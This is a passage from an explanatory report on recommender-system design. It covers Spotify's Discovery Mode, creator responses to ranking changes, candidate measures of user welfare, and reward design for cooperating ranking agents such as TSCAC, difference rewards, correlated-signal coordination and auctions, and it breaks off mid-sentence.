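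Aguiar and Waldfogel (2025) made this kind of comparison for Spotify's playlists from 2017 to 2020. Spotify promoted new songs from independent labels more than their later success justified, at least compared with playlists run by the major labels. The independents' share of new-music promotion rose from 38% to 55%, and a place on these playlists greatly increased a song's streams. This helps explain why the major labels' share of Spotify's royalties fell.

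Spotify may have wanted to depend less on the major labels. But Aguiar and Waldfogel also found that it used its growing number of playlist slots to test more independent songs, and discovered successful ones. Testing unknown songs lowers the average success of promoted songs, even when the platform has no favourites. The over-promotion could therefore reflect a conflict with the major labels, ordinary exploration, or both.

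Spotify's Discovery Mode is a clearer case because a commercial deal directly affects the recommendation. An artist or label selects songs, and Spotify adds that selection as a signal to the algorithms behind some of its personalised listening. According to Spotify's *Discovery Mode* page, the signal makes a song more likely to appear but does not guarantee it, and the system tracks when listeners don't engage with the song. In exchange, Spotify keeps a 30% commission on the resulting royalties, as it confirmed in MusicTech's *Artists criticise Spotify’s Discovery feed for deducting 30% of royalties*. The commission first covered streams in Radio and Autoplay, and Spotify's help page *Discovery Mode contexts* now also lists several kinds of personalised mix.

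A song that keeps 70% of its royalty needs about 1.43 times as many streams (1/0.7) to earn the same amount, so a song with 1,000 streams a month in these settings would need about 1,430. One artist might achieve that while competitors stay out. If all of them join and their boosts cancel out, each returns to 1,000 streams and is paid for the equivalent of 700. Members of the House Judiciary Committee (2021) warned of this kind of "race to the bottom" in a letter to Spotify. Spotify (2021) replied that the programme was a marketing tool that gives artists a say in how listeners discover music.

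Spotify's interests conflict with the listener's when it would earn more from a slightly worse match. How much the listener loses depends on how much weight Spotify gives the signal and how quickly skipped songs drop out again. *“Dance to my Tune!” Discovery Mode and Built-In Recommendation Bias* (Gambato and Sandrini, 2025) presents a theoretical model in which the platform promotes the cheapest content available and listeners get a worse selection. This prediction depends on assumptions about how Spotify and its listeners behave. Measuring the loss would require withholding the signal from randomly chosen listeners and comparing what they and other listeners think of their recommendations.

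A court case might have made some of this information public. In November 2025 a subscriber, Genevieve Capolongo, sued Spotify, alleging that it sold "modern payola" while calling its playlists personalised. Spotify called the suit "nonsense", Music Business Worldwide reported in *Spotify calls ‘payola’ lawsuit ‘nonsense’ as class action targets playlist practices*. On 30 April 2026 a federal judge sent the case to arbitration because of the terms Capolongo had accepted, Legal Newsline reported. The judge did not decide whether Discovery Mode is lawful, according to The IP Press' *Capolongo v. Spotify and Platform-Controlled Dispute Design*.

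Spotify tells users in its terms that the selection and placement of content "may be influenced by commercial considerations", according to ConductAtlas' *Spotify Terms and Conditions*. The clause does not identify which songs were affected by commercial deals.

### How exposure changes what creators make

Creators change what they make in response to the ranking, although the studies of users and platforms mostly treat the supply of content as fixed. Facebook is the best-known case. In January 2018 it announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", such as conversations between friends, over passive reading and watching. Comments and reshares then counted for much more than likes. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported on internal documents in which Facebook researchers warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage and sensationalism to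 get a reaction.

Facebook had presented the change as good for its users, but an angry argument produces as many comments as a friendly conversation, and creators could start arguments on purpose. Better predictions of who would comment would have made the problem worse. The documents are weaker evidence than an experiment. Facebook changed the feed for everyone, so there is no unaffected group of creators to compare against when estimating how much of the shift the new ranking caused.

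*How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) reports an experiment with 4.9 million Twitter users in September 2021. For two weeks, Twitter multiplied the ranking scores of a randomly chosen third of them by 16, so that other people saw their tweets more often and in better positions. These users received an average of 724 likes, retweets and replies, compared with 269 in the control group. The median was eight in both groups, so a minority of users got most of the extra engagement.

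Over the next two weeks, boosted users spent about six minutes longer on Twitter than the control group, an increase of 1%. Further analysis found that receiving extra engagement led people to post more and to like more of others' tweets. Most users responded very little. For each extra reaction, the average user spent another 8.4 seconds on Twitter, while users in the most responsive 1% spent more than two extra minutes.

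Attention therefore works as a reward for some creators, as Facebook's experience would suggest. But Mummalaneni and colleagues counted tweets without examining whether they became angrier, better or more repetitive. They also didn't measure what readers lost by seeing boosted tweets ahead of others that Twitter expected them to find more engaging. And a platform can't give every creator this benefit, because if Twitter multiplied every score by 16, the order of the feed would stay the same.

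In *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues measured both sides of this trade-off on a video platform with more than 380 million daily users. For eight days in January 2021, the platform hid videos by some of its most popular creators from a random 10% of users and used another 10% as a control group. The researchers analysed 100,000 people from the two groups who had watched and uploaded videos in the previous month. The creators recommended to the treated group were about 26% less popular by follower count.

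The treated group watched 1.34% less and uploaded 2.71% more videos. Their uploads drew about as many likes, comments and shares as the control group's, so the extra videos do not seem to have been worse. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the treatment also affected who uploaded. Zeng and colleagues offer two explanations for the increase, which the experiment can't distinguish. People who watch less have more time to make videos, and people who see modestly popular creators may think they have a chance of becoming popular too.

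Watch time fell by 1.34% because the platform deliberately overrode the recommender's correct prediction that famous creators would hold people's attention. The conflict is between what viewers watch most readily today and how much other people will make for them to watch later. It is unclear whether viewers were worse off, since nobody asked them and they may not have missed the lost watch time.

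The experiment also covered only a tenth of users for eight days, so it can't show how smaller or famous creators would respond to a permanent change for everyone. Most of the people who could see the treated users' new videos still had the old recommender, which favoured famous creators. If the platform hid famous creators from everyone, smaller creators would gain viewers as well as encouragement, and the famous ones might post less or leave.

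## Choosing a measure of user welfare

People watched less after a video platform hid famous creators from them, but watching less may have left them better or worse off. To find out which in cases like this, a designer needs a measure of user welfare that can rise when engagement falls.

### How longer sessions can leave people worse off

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that wants users to be happy but sees only what they do. The paper compares a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who empties the bowl may love chips, or may be hoping that the host will move it out of reach. A well-meaning host who refills the bowl because the guest keeps eating can therefore make things worse.

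In the model, an impulsive self and a reflective self share one user. The reflective self decides whether to open the app. After each item, there is a probability $p$ that the impulsive self goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the content's "moreishness". The reflective self gets an average value $\bar{v}$ from each item until it loses interest, and its interest survives each item with probability $q$. Every item also costs $W$, the value of whatever the user could have done instead. The reflective self's expected net benefit $S$ and the expected number of items $T$ are then

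$$E[S] = \frac{\bar{v}-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The first term in each formula covers the items the user wanted. The second covers those seen after the user lost interest, which take time and provide no benefit. If the net benefit would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app.

Suppose $\bar{v} = 2$ and $W = 1$, and the platform tries two changes to its feed:

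| Feed | $p$ | $q$ | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.875 | 8 | 8 |

Sessions grow from five items to eight in both cases, so the platform can't tell from session length which change it has made. If it keeps increasing moreishness, sessions reach ten items when $p$ is 5/6. The net benefit is then zero, and any further increase makes the user quit "cold turkey".

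The model doesn't show how often real feeds resemble the second row, or how much engagement a platform would lose by serving the reflective self. In a different model, *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) finds that a single policy can come close to maximizing both user benefit and engagement.

### Six candidate measures

| Measure | What it captures | Cost | Sampling bias | How to game it |
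|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey after viewing | The viewer's verdict on one item | Interruptions, and few answers | Only some views trigger it, and only some people answer | The platform picks flattering wording or timing; creators ask fans for top marks |
| Predicted survey answers | An estimate of that verdict for every view | A model and a steady supply of fresh answers | The survey's own bias, plus errors on unusual users and topics | Creators copy whatever the model associates with good answers |
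| Stated interests | What people want before they see it | Effort from users | Few people fill in settings | Creators mislabel videos; the platform offers a narrow list of topics |
| Long-run retention | Whether people choose to come back | Months of waiting with a control group | People who stay for lack of an alternative look satisfied | Notifications and obstacles to leaving; creators' cliffhangers |
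| Regret | Time people wish they had spent differently | Questions after the session or the next day | People who have quit are missing, and memories are unreliable | The platform asks only after short sessions; creators make trivial videos look educational |
| Outcomes outside the app | Well-being, knowledge, hostility and so on | Large, long studies | Volunteers who finish the study | The platform reports only the favourable outcomes |

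Kuaishou asks some viewers "Are you satisfied with this video?" and lets them answer satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, Yu et al., 2026) reports that the question appears on about 0.5% of views and that viewers click an answer in fewer than 2% of those cases, which is less than one answer per 10,000 views. The question also appears only after seven seconds or half the video, so viewers who leave after three seconds because the title misled them are never asked.

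Li and colleagues trained a ranker partly on these answers and tested it for a week in two parts of the app. Satisfied answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%, and time in the app rose by 0.4% and 0.3%. At least in the short run, Kuaishou did not have to choose between satisfaction and engagement. Li and colleagues validate the survey by showing that people engage more with videos they call satisfying. Some agreement between answers and behaviour is reassuring, but the survey adds information only where the two disagree.

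Answers also depend on the wording. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) combines experience shared by seven large platforms at a workshop with leaked documents and published studies. Participants had found that people answer "Does this post make you angry?" differently from "Do you think this post would make people angry?" On five-point scales, most answers were 4 or 5. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether a post was "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. If so, the survey could hardly be an independent check on those measures.

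Because answers are rare, platforms train models to predict them for every view. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, so they explained about 4% of the variation. Weak predictions can still change a feed. When Facebook used predicted answers to a "worth your time" question to rank political posts in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test.

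Predictions can also end up measuring engagement again, since they rely heavily on recorded behaviour. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (Shao, He and colleagues, 2026) examines cases where Kuaishou's signals conflict, such as when a video ranks high on watch time but low on likes. Its model assigns more uncertainty to such videos. Across 3 million samples, this uncertainty had a correlation of 0.65 with the gap between the rankings implied by behaviour and by questionnaires. A platform that can ask only a few survey questions could therefore ask more of them about videos whose signals conflict.

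However, the "user satisfaction metrics" in their live test are seven-day retention, time in the app, views, likes and similar behaviour, and the test reports no questionnaire answers. *MTRec* (2025) likewise cites a 7% rise in viewing time as evidence that its model, which is meant to capture satisfaction, gives better recommendations. The moreish feed in the example above would also have passed a test based on viewing time.

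Stated interests avoid this problem but can be poor guides to what people will watch. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) recall that one of them ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, from Netflix's DVD service and returned it unwatched after four months. The interest was real, but this author watched the film only later, on a 15-hour flight with little else to do.

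Retention is more likely to reflect considered choices, because in Kleinberg and colleagues' model the reflective self decides whether to open the app. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) uses people's probability of returning to separate how useful a feed is from how tempting it is. But retention responds late to falling welfare. In the example, the user still comes back after their net benefit falls from 5 to 2. Someone whose alternative was worth 1.5 per item instead of 1 would leave. The platform would then lose the users with the best alternatives and see longer sessions among those who remain.

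A short test can even show the opposite of the long-term effect. Facebook removed some of its quality signals for a random group of users, and Cunningham and colleagues report that these users' activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but above the control group's after three months. Kuaishou's seven-day measure is too short to detect reversals like these.

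Asking users about regret comes closer to measuring moreishness. If users of the more moreish feed reported how many items they had wanted, they would say five on average, compared with the eight they watched. The platform shouldn't simply minimise this difference, though, because people who never open the app regret nothing. Moreish content can also be better. Suppose each item's value in the original feed rises by $0.8p$. The user is then best off at $p = 0.5$, where they watch one unwanted item per session but get a net benefit of 6, compared with 5 from a feed that causes no regret.

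Many critics of feeds care most about outcomes outside the app, which are the hardest to measure. Ranking changes typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 SD within six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A simple comparison needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 SD.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) came close to that scale, testing five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months with 9,386 people. Across all five, hostility between supporters of different parties fell by about 0.03 SD and well-being did not change detectably. Survey responses fell from 16,823 at the start to 3,739 at the end, although the researchers found no sign that the people who dropped out were different. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's 2024 call for entries, also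 titled *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, estimated that recruiting and paying participants would cost about $50,000 per ranking.

Participants rated their experience slightly worse. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the team's post, suggests that more news about the other side may be "just kind of a downer". In an experiment on Bluesky around the 2024 US election, people had a positive experience with feeds that toned down extreme content. Northwestern University (2026) reports that the engagement-based feed made users worse at perceiving social norms. A satisfaction survey would miss that effect, because people can't report that they are wrong about what others think.

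### When to recommend nothing

Sometimes a recommender has nothing to show that is as good as what the user would otherwise do. Anwar and colleagues give every option two scores: enrichment, which is what the user wants on reflection, and temptation, which is its immediate appeal. The user picks the option with the highest weighted sum. The scores below are invented, with a weight of 0.4 on enrichment and 0.6 on temptation:

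| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle-repair lesson | 8 | 2 | 4.4 |
| Comedy clip | 5 | 6 | 5.6 |
| Scrolling in another app | 1 | 8 | 5.2 |
| Studying for an exam | 9 | 3 | 5.4 |

For someone who would otherwise scroll in another app, the comedy clip is the best recommendation. They would watch it instead of scrolling, which raises their enrichment from 1 to 5, but they would ignore the repair lesson. For a student who would otherwise study, the same clip lowers enrichment from 9 to 5, so the platform should not recommend it. Anwar and colleagues tested their recommender on simulated users and film ratings. They consider the model better suited to YouTube or Netflix, where people choose what to play, than to a social feed, where being shown an item is almost the same as consuming it.

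Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, turn the idea into two rules for apps that suggest places to go. An outing's net benefit $U$ is the enjoyment minus the cost of the trip. Under the first rule, the app suggests a place only if

$$\Pr[U \ge 0] \ge \alpha$$

so that the user is likely enough to come out ahead. Under the second, it suggests a place only if the expected regret is below a limit, where regret is the net benefit of the best available place minus that of the suggested one. If no place passes, the app stays silent and the user chooses alone. A mediocre restaurant next door could pass the first rule and fail the second.

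They simulated 250 travellers in an artificial city for 60 days and measured the results on the last day:

| Recommender | Mean net benefit | Trips with a net loss | Suggestions withheld | Travellers worse off than without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 41.5% | 100% | – |
| Standard | 0.089 | 36.7% | 33.2% | 39.7% |
| Probability rule ($\alpha = 0.6$) | 0.231 | 24.8% | 62.0% | 32.2% |
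| Regret rule | 0.242 | 22.8% | 45.4% | 31.3% |
| Perfect knowledge of preferences | 0.377 | 17.6% | 40.9% | 27.8% |

Each rule closes about half the gap between the standard recommender and the one with perfect knowledge. More caution doesn't always help, because with $\alpha$ at 0.9 or above the app makes no suggestions, so travellers miss the good ones. These results come from simulations in which people's preferences follow the researchers' assumptions.

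To apply either rule to a feed, a designer would replace the cost of the trip with the value of the user's time, but it is difficult to estimate what the user would have done instead. Kleinberg and colleagues propose an easier test for feeds that play continuously, which is to insert a break. Users who are still interested will carry on, while those who were watching on impulse get a chance to stop. If many leave at the break, the content is probably moreish.

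*Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) simulated a feed with one module that promoted engagement and another that discouraged long sessions. Compulsive use fell, but many simulated users eventually left altogether, which a platform may dislike. When both modules learned from every interaction, more users settled into moderate use.

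### Whether reflection should outrank behaviour

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's "actual" ones, and critics call this kind of priority paternalistic. Someone who watches comedy clips after a hard day and later says a documentary would have been better may only be saying what sounds respectable. They gave up half an hour to watch the clips and nothing to give that answer. The platform also influences which preferences count as reflective by deciding what to ask and when.

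Ranking by behaviour doesn't avoid the problem, because platforms influence behaviour too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document on hiding the number of likes: 0.72% of users turned the feature on when it was off by default, while 35% left it on when Meta turned it on for them. Inferring preferences from behaviour would therefore suggest that almost nobody wants hidden likes under the first default, and that about a third of users do under the second.

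A welfare measure is most open to the charge of paternalism when it doesn't depend on the user's own judgement. Participants in the study by Stray and colleagues had not asked to become less hostile to the other party, and they liked their feeds slightly less. Lower hostility may well be good for a democracy, but a designer who pursues it should call it a public goal and keep it separate from user welfare.

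A feed is easier to defend if it prioritises people's considered views about how they spend their time and lets them overrule it. The best evidence of those views comes from people who act on them. Someone who chooses to turn on breaks, for example, has accepted a small inconvenience to limit their later use. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest tracking how many people do this, because if the number rises as a platform optimises for engagement, the extra engagement is probably unwanted.

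### Adding up welfare across users

The way a platform samples survey answers affects how much weight each user gets. Suppose nine people watch 20 videos a day each and a tenth person watches 420. If the platform asks about randomly chosen views, about 70% of its questions will go to the tenth person. If that person loves the feed, the average rating will be high even if the other nine are bored. Averaging each person's answers first, and then averaging across people, gives all ten the same weight.

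Even with equal weights, a designer must decide how to trade one person's gain against another's loss. In the travel simulation, the standard recommender raised the mean benefit and made 43.8% of travellers better off, but it made 39.7% worse off. A designer who adds up benefits would launch it, while one who gives losses extra weight might not. Adding up benefits also assumes that a rating of 4 out of 5 means the same to everyone, which no survey can establish.

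Averages can hide concentrated harm. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an average change of 1% may be a 10% change for a tenth of users, and that diet videos are fine for many people but may harm someone with an eating disorder. They describe a change at YouTube that aimed to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users most exposed to it, instead of among average users.

Each person in a live experiment sees only one version, so designers can compare groups but can't count how many individuals a change harmed. They can therefore set a limit on harm to groups in advance, such as refusing any launch that makes the most exposed 5% of users worse off, though where to set that limit is an ethical choice.

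### Choosing, checking and replacing a measure

For a short-video feed, a reasonable main measure is people's answers to "Was this worth your time?", averaged per person. People will say yes for almost any tolerable video, so the scale needs several positive options. The platform should ask about randomly chosen views, including videos that people skipped, and ask some of the questions the next day, when the pull of the video has faded. It can use predicted answers to help rank videos, but it should use only real answers to judge whether the feed has improved.

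The measure used as a check should go wrong for different reasons than the measure it checks. Return rates over at least three months work well, along with asking people how much time they had wanted to spend. Watch time is unsuitable because it rises when content is hard to stop watching.

Both measures should be compared across randomly assigned versions of the feed, because comparing long sessions with short ones can mislead. In the more moreish feed from the first example, an eight-item session gives the user an average net benefit of about 1.7, and a one-item session gives 1. Longer sessions look better, even though the change that lengthened them reduced the user's net benefit by 3.

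Before the first test, the designer should write down the conditions for replacing the main measure. One option is to replace it if it rises while the measure used to check it falls, by more than the margin of error, in two experiments in a row. Another is to replace it if creators coach viewers on how to answer. Changing the question's wording or timing also counts as replacing the measure, so the old and new versions should run side by side for a few months. Otherwise the platform could raise its score by changing the question.

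## Setting the rewards of cooperating agents

After choosing a measure of user welfare, a feed's designer still has to decide how much weight to give it relative to other goals, such as watch time. The designer then has to give each agent a reward that leads it to pursue the combined goal, even though the agent controls only part of the feed.

Suppose a feed can fill a slot with either of two videos. Viewers watch video A for 60 seconds on average, and 40% of them call it worthwhile. They watch video B for 40 seconds on average, and 80% call it worthwhile. "Satisfaction" below means the share of viewers who call what they watched worthwhile.

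### Weights, floors and Pareto searches

A weighted sum turns the two figures into one score:

$$\text{score} = \text{watch time} + w \times \text{satisfaction}$$

The weight $w$ is the number of seconds the designer would give up to raise satisfaction from 0% to 100%. A scores $60 + 0.4w$ and B scores $40 + 0.8w$, so the feed shows only A when $w$ is below 50 and only B when it is above 50. At exactly 50, A, B and every mixture of them tie, so no weight reliably produces a mixture.

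A constraint sets a minimum instead of a weight, but the minimum implies a weight even if nobody calculates it. Suppose the designer maximises watch time but requires average satisfaction of at least 60%. If A fills a share $x$ of the slots, average satisfaction is $0.8 - 0.4x$, so A can fill at most half of them. Average watch time is then 50 seconds, 10 less than if the feed showed only A. Raising the minimum by one percentage point would reduce watch time by another half second, or 50 seconds per unit of satisfaction. This is the same as the weight on satisfaction at which the weighted sum switches videos.

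Weights and floors respond differently when the videos change. The table shows what each rule does with the original videos and after either of two changes:

| Rule | Original videos | Viewers watch A for 70 s | 90% call B worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum with $w = 60$ | Only B: 40 s, 80% | Only A: 70 s, 40% | Only B: 40 s, 90% |
| Most watch time, with satisfaction at least 60% | Half A: 50 s, 60% | Half A: 55 s, 60% | 60% A: 52 s, 60% |
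| Most satisfaction, with watch time at least 50 s | Half A: 50 s, 60% | One third A: 50 s, 67% | Half A: 50 s, 65% |

Ten more seconds of watching A are enough to make the weighted sum favor A, which halves satisfaction. Setting a minimum satisfaction level prevents this, but users then gain nothing when B improves, because the feed shows more of A and satisfaction stays at 60%.

The rule in the last row starts with the same feed as the one above it, but both changes make users more satisfied. A designer who wants to serve user welfare should therefore maximise satisfaction and set the floor on watch time. But the agents will then find whatever raises the satisfaction measure, including by exploiting its errors, so the designer has even more need of an independent check on it.

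If the floor is set too high, agents have no valid choice. For example, no mixture of A and B reaches 85% satisfaction. A floor on average satisfaction also allows a feed to show half its users only A, as long as the other half see only B.

A Pareto search looks for options that cannot improve on one goal without doing worse on another. It would discard a video that people watch for 35 seconds and 50% call worthwhile, because B is better on both counts, but it would keep A, B and every mixture of them. A designer can use the search to see these options, but someone still has to choose among them. If the platform launches whichever option the search returns, the algorithm's settings determine which one users get.

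### Two-stage constrained actor-critic

*Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation* (Cai, Xue and colleagues, 2023) describes a ranking method that Kuaishou launched. The method aims to maximise watch time over a session while keeping other responses, such as likes and shares, above set minimums.

The standard approach is to search for a weight for each minimum and train on the resulting weighted sum. Cai and colleagues give two reasons why this works badly for short videos. First, training takes a long time, so trying many combinations of weights is slow. Second, every view produces a watch time, but in the public dataset they used, only 1.6% of views received a like and 0.24% a comment. A single model trained on the sum therefore learns mostly about watch time.

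Their method, TSCAC, avoids the search. Like MMRF, it uses critics, which predict future rewards, and actors, which choose videos.

1. In stage one, each secondary response gets its own critic and actor. The actor for shares, for example, learns to choose videos that people will share, and ignores watch time.
2. In stage two, another critic learns to predict watch time.
3. The main actor then learns to raise watch time, with a penalty for moving away from what the stage-one actors would choose.

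With $n$ stage-one actors and equally strict penalties, the main actor aims for these probabilities:

$$\pi^*(v) \propto \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(v)\right)^{1/n} \exp\left(\frac{A(v)}{n\lambda}\right)$$

Here $\pi_i(v)$ is the probability that stage-one actor $i$ chooses video $v$, $A(v)$ is the extra watch time the video is expected to bring, and $\lambda$ sets how strict the penalty is. A video gets a high probability if the stage-one actors often choose it and it holds people's attention.

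Suppose the only stage-one actor learned from satisfaction and chooses A 20% of the time and B 80%. A brings 20 more seconds than B. With $\lambda = 20$, the main actor shows A about 40% of the time and satisfaction is 64%. With $\lambda = 10$, it shows A about 65% of the time and satisfaction drops to 54%. A required minimum of 60% would rule out the second setting. TSCAC keeps the main actor close to the others but does not enforce a minimum on responses such as satisfaction, so the designer has to find a suitable $\lambda$ by testing.

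Cai and colleagues tested the method on Kuaishou's kind of traffic, in a live short-video app. They trained the models for a couple of days, froze them and measured one day of use. The figures are changes from the app's existing ranker:

| Method | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (RCPO) | +0.31% | −0.71% | +0.15% | −1.31% |
| Stage one only | +0.12% | +5.01% | +1.95% | −0.10% |
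| Both stages (TSCAC) | +0.38% | +3.38% | +1.73% | −0.62% |

TSCAC did better than the weighted sum on every measure. Stage one alone also raised watch time, even though its actor was not rewarded for watch time. Adding stage two gained another 0.26 points of watch time but lost about 1.6 points of shares. The test did not measure what a share is worth to users, so we can't tell whether that was a good trade. Comments fell slightly, but by less than the 1% that Cai and colleagues treat as statistically significant.

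On the public dataset, the researchers estimated that, compared with a model that imitated the logged recommender, TSCAC would raise watch time by 2.2% and likes by 19%, and reduce "hate" responses by 19%. A Pareto method reduced hate responses by 57% but also reduced watch time by 7.4%, and they rated it lower for the same reason as in the tests of MMRF.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation* (Cai, Zhan and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, gives a commercial reason for putting watch time first. Companies compete for users' scarce attention, whereas a user can share or comment on several platforms, so those other responses "could be sacrificed mildly". The method does not depend on this reason. A designer could train the stage-one actor on watch time and the main actor on predicted satisfaction, which would resemble the last rule in the table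 of weights and floors. A separate critic for satisfaction would help, since survey answers are even rarer than comments.

### Giving each agent credit for its own contribution

The simplest way to reward several agents is to give each one the team's total score. Suppose the goal is the weighted sum with $w = 60$, so that showing A scores 84 and showing B scores 88. A retrieval agent adds B to a list that would otherwise contain only A, and a ranking agent puts B first. A caption agent writes a caption that nobody reads, but it receives 88, the same as the other two.

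This shared reward gives the caption agent no reason to improve. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) calls this problem free-riding when it occurs in teams of language models. The reward is also noisy. If the ranking agent experiments by putting A first, the retrieval agent does the same good work as before but its reward falls to 84. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, point out that this noise grows with the number of agents.

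A difference reward compares the team's result with what it would have been if one agent had taken a default action:

$$D_i = R(a_i, a_{-i}) - R(c_i, a_{-i})$$

$R$ is the team's result, $a_i$ is what agent $i$ did, $a_{-i}$ is what the others did, and $c_i$ is the default. If the retrieval agent's default is to offer only A, its difference reward is 88 − 84 = 4. The ranking agent also gets 4 if its default is to put A first. The caption agent gets 88 − 88 = 0, because the result would have been the same without a caption.

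An agent cannot change the second term of its difference reward, so anything it does to raise that reward raises the team's result by the same amount. This holds for any team goal, good or bad. If the goal were watch time alone, the retrieval agent would get 40 − 60 = −20 for finding B and would learn to stop finding it.

The default is hard to choose. If the retrieval agent's default were an empty list, with a score of zero, the agent would get a difference reward of 88. Its best action would stay the same, because every action's reward would rise by the same amount, but the high reward could mislead a designer who compares agents to decide which to keep. Foerster and colleagues' method, COMA, replaces the default's score with the average score of the agent's possible actions, weighted by how often it currently takes each one. If the ranking agent puts B first 75% of the time, the average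 score is 87, so the agent gets +1 for putting B first and −3 for putting A first.

Rewarding an agent for its own contribution also requires an estimate of what would have happened if it had acted differently. COMA uses a critic for this, but teams of language models allow a more direct method. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) replace one message in a recorded run with an alternative and let the remaining agents finish the job again. With four reruns per alternative, their ranking of the messages had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference based on 16 reruns. Two such references agreed with each other only slightly better, at 0.73, while a critic trained on the same runs reached 0.29.

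This works if the record contains everything that affects the rest of the run. A feed's record does not contain the viewer. A platform can rerun its agents to see which video they would have chosen, but it can't observe how the viewer would have responded to that video. To estimate the response, it needs either a model of the viewer, which will have errors, or an experiment that shows different videos to randomly chosen people. Wang's *GEAR* used simulation to test counterfactual credit among agents that each handle one part of a game platform. The agents' team reward combined player retention, diversity and engagement, and they beat several other methods on simulated players.

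### Coordinating agents that cannot talk to each other

Even with suitable rewards, agents can fail to coordinate. Suppose a page has two modules that each show video A or video B, and the designer doesn't want anyone to see the same video twice. One module has to show A and the other B, but if each chooses at random, they will show the same video half the time.

Alibaba's shopping app Taobao had a similar problem. Separate teams ran the modules on its pages, and phones could appear in all of them at once. *Learning to Collaborate in Multi-Module Recommendation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning without Communication* (He, An and colleagues, 2020) added a network that uses the user's profile and history to send each module a signal, a list of 64 numbers. The modules never exchange messages. They learn to act on their signals while the network learns to send signals that raise their combined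 reward. The idea comes from correlated equilibrium in game theory, where everyone does best by following a shared signal. Traffic lights are the usual example, since a driver who sees green is better off going if the others stop at red.

He and colleagues tested the system on three days of Taobao records with two modules. They measured precision, the share of top-ranked items that users had clicked, summed across the two modules. The full system scored 0.615, compared with 0.495 without a term that encouraged the signals to vary during training and 0.422 for a similar system with no signals. COMA scored lowest of all the methods, at 0.204, so a sound rule for assigning credit does not guarantee good results in practice.

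The reward was clicks, and the offline test could only reorder items that Taobao had already shown. In a simulator with more items to choose from, the full system performed slightly worse in the less popular module but achieved a higher total. The reward favored this trade-off, but it could matter to shoppers who prefer that module. To use such signals for user welfare, a designer would have to replace clicks with a welfare measure for the whole page.

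### Auctions and contracts

Ranganathan and colleagues suggest coordinating agents through mechanisms such as auctions, in which each agent's bid indicates how much a decision matters to its goals.

Shabadi and Mallik (2026), in *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives*, give each goal its own agent. At regular intervals, every agent proposes an action and submits a bid, and the highest bidder takes control until the next round. Without a penalty for bidding, all the agents learn to bid too much, so they subtract a penalty proportional to the bid, either from the winner's reward or from everyone's. They prove that if only the winner is penalised, then under certain conditions the agent with the most to gain from control wins it in any equilibrium where agents do not randomise their bids.

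In one test, a simulated robot tries to feed eight moving cats before they disappear, with one agent for each cat. The score is the number of requests met minus the number missed:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Auction in which everyone pays | 72.5 |
| Auction in which only the winner pays | 49.4 |
| One agent, with requests weighted by urgency | 51.8 |
| One agent, unweighted | −51.6 |

The choice of auction mattered a lot, and a well-designed weighted sum did about as well as the weaker version of the auction. Shabadi and Mallik also tried two video games. In one of them, most bids were zero, so they suggest the improvement may have come from splitting up the goals rather than from the bidding.

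The designer still has to choose a weight when agents compete in an auction. Suppose a watch-time agent and a satisfaction agent bid for the next slot. The first gains 20 seconds if the feed shows A instead of B, and the second gains 0.4 units of satisfaction if it shows B. Their bids are comparable only if the designer has decided how much reward a unit of satisfaction is worth. If a second is worth 1 and a unit of satisfaction is worth 60, the satisfaction agent gains 24 and should win. If a unit of satisfaction is worth only 40, that agent gains 16 and should lose. The break-even value is 50, as in the weighted sum. Shabadi and Mallik also warn that one very urgent goal can beat several less urgent ones that are worth more in total. An agent with a strong interest in one video could therefore outbid agents for several goals that most users share.

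Contracts suit agents whose effort the designer cannot observe. Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that can take a costly action or a free one, while the principal sees only the outcome. To apply their numbers to a feed, suppose an agent can analyse a whole video at a cost of 0.8 or glance at the title for free. Careful analysis leads to a good recommendation 90% of the time and a glance 10% of the time. The platform values a good recommendation at 14/9, or about 1.56, and pays the agent $b$ for each one. The agent will do the careful work if

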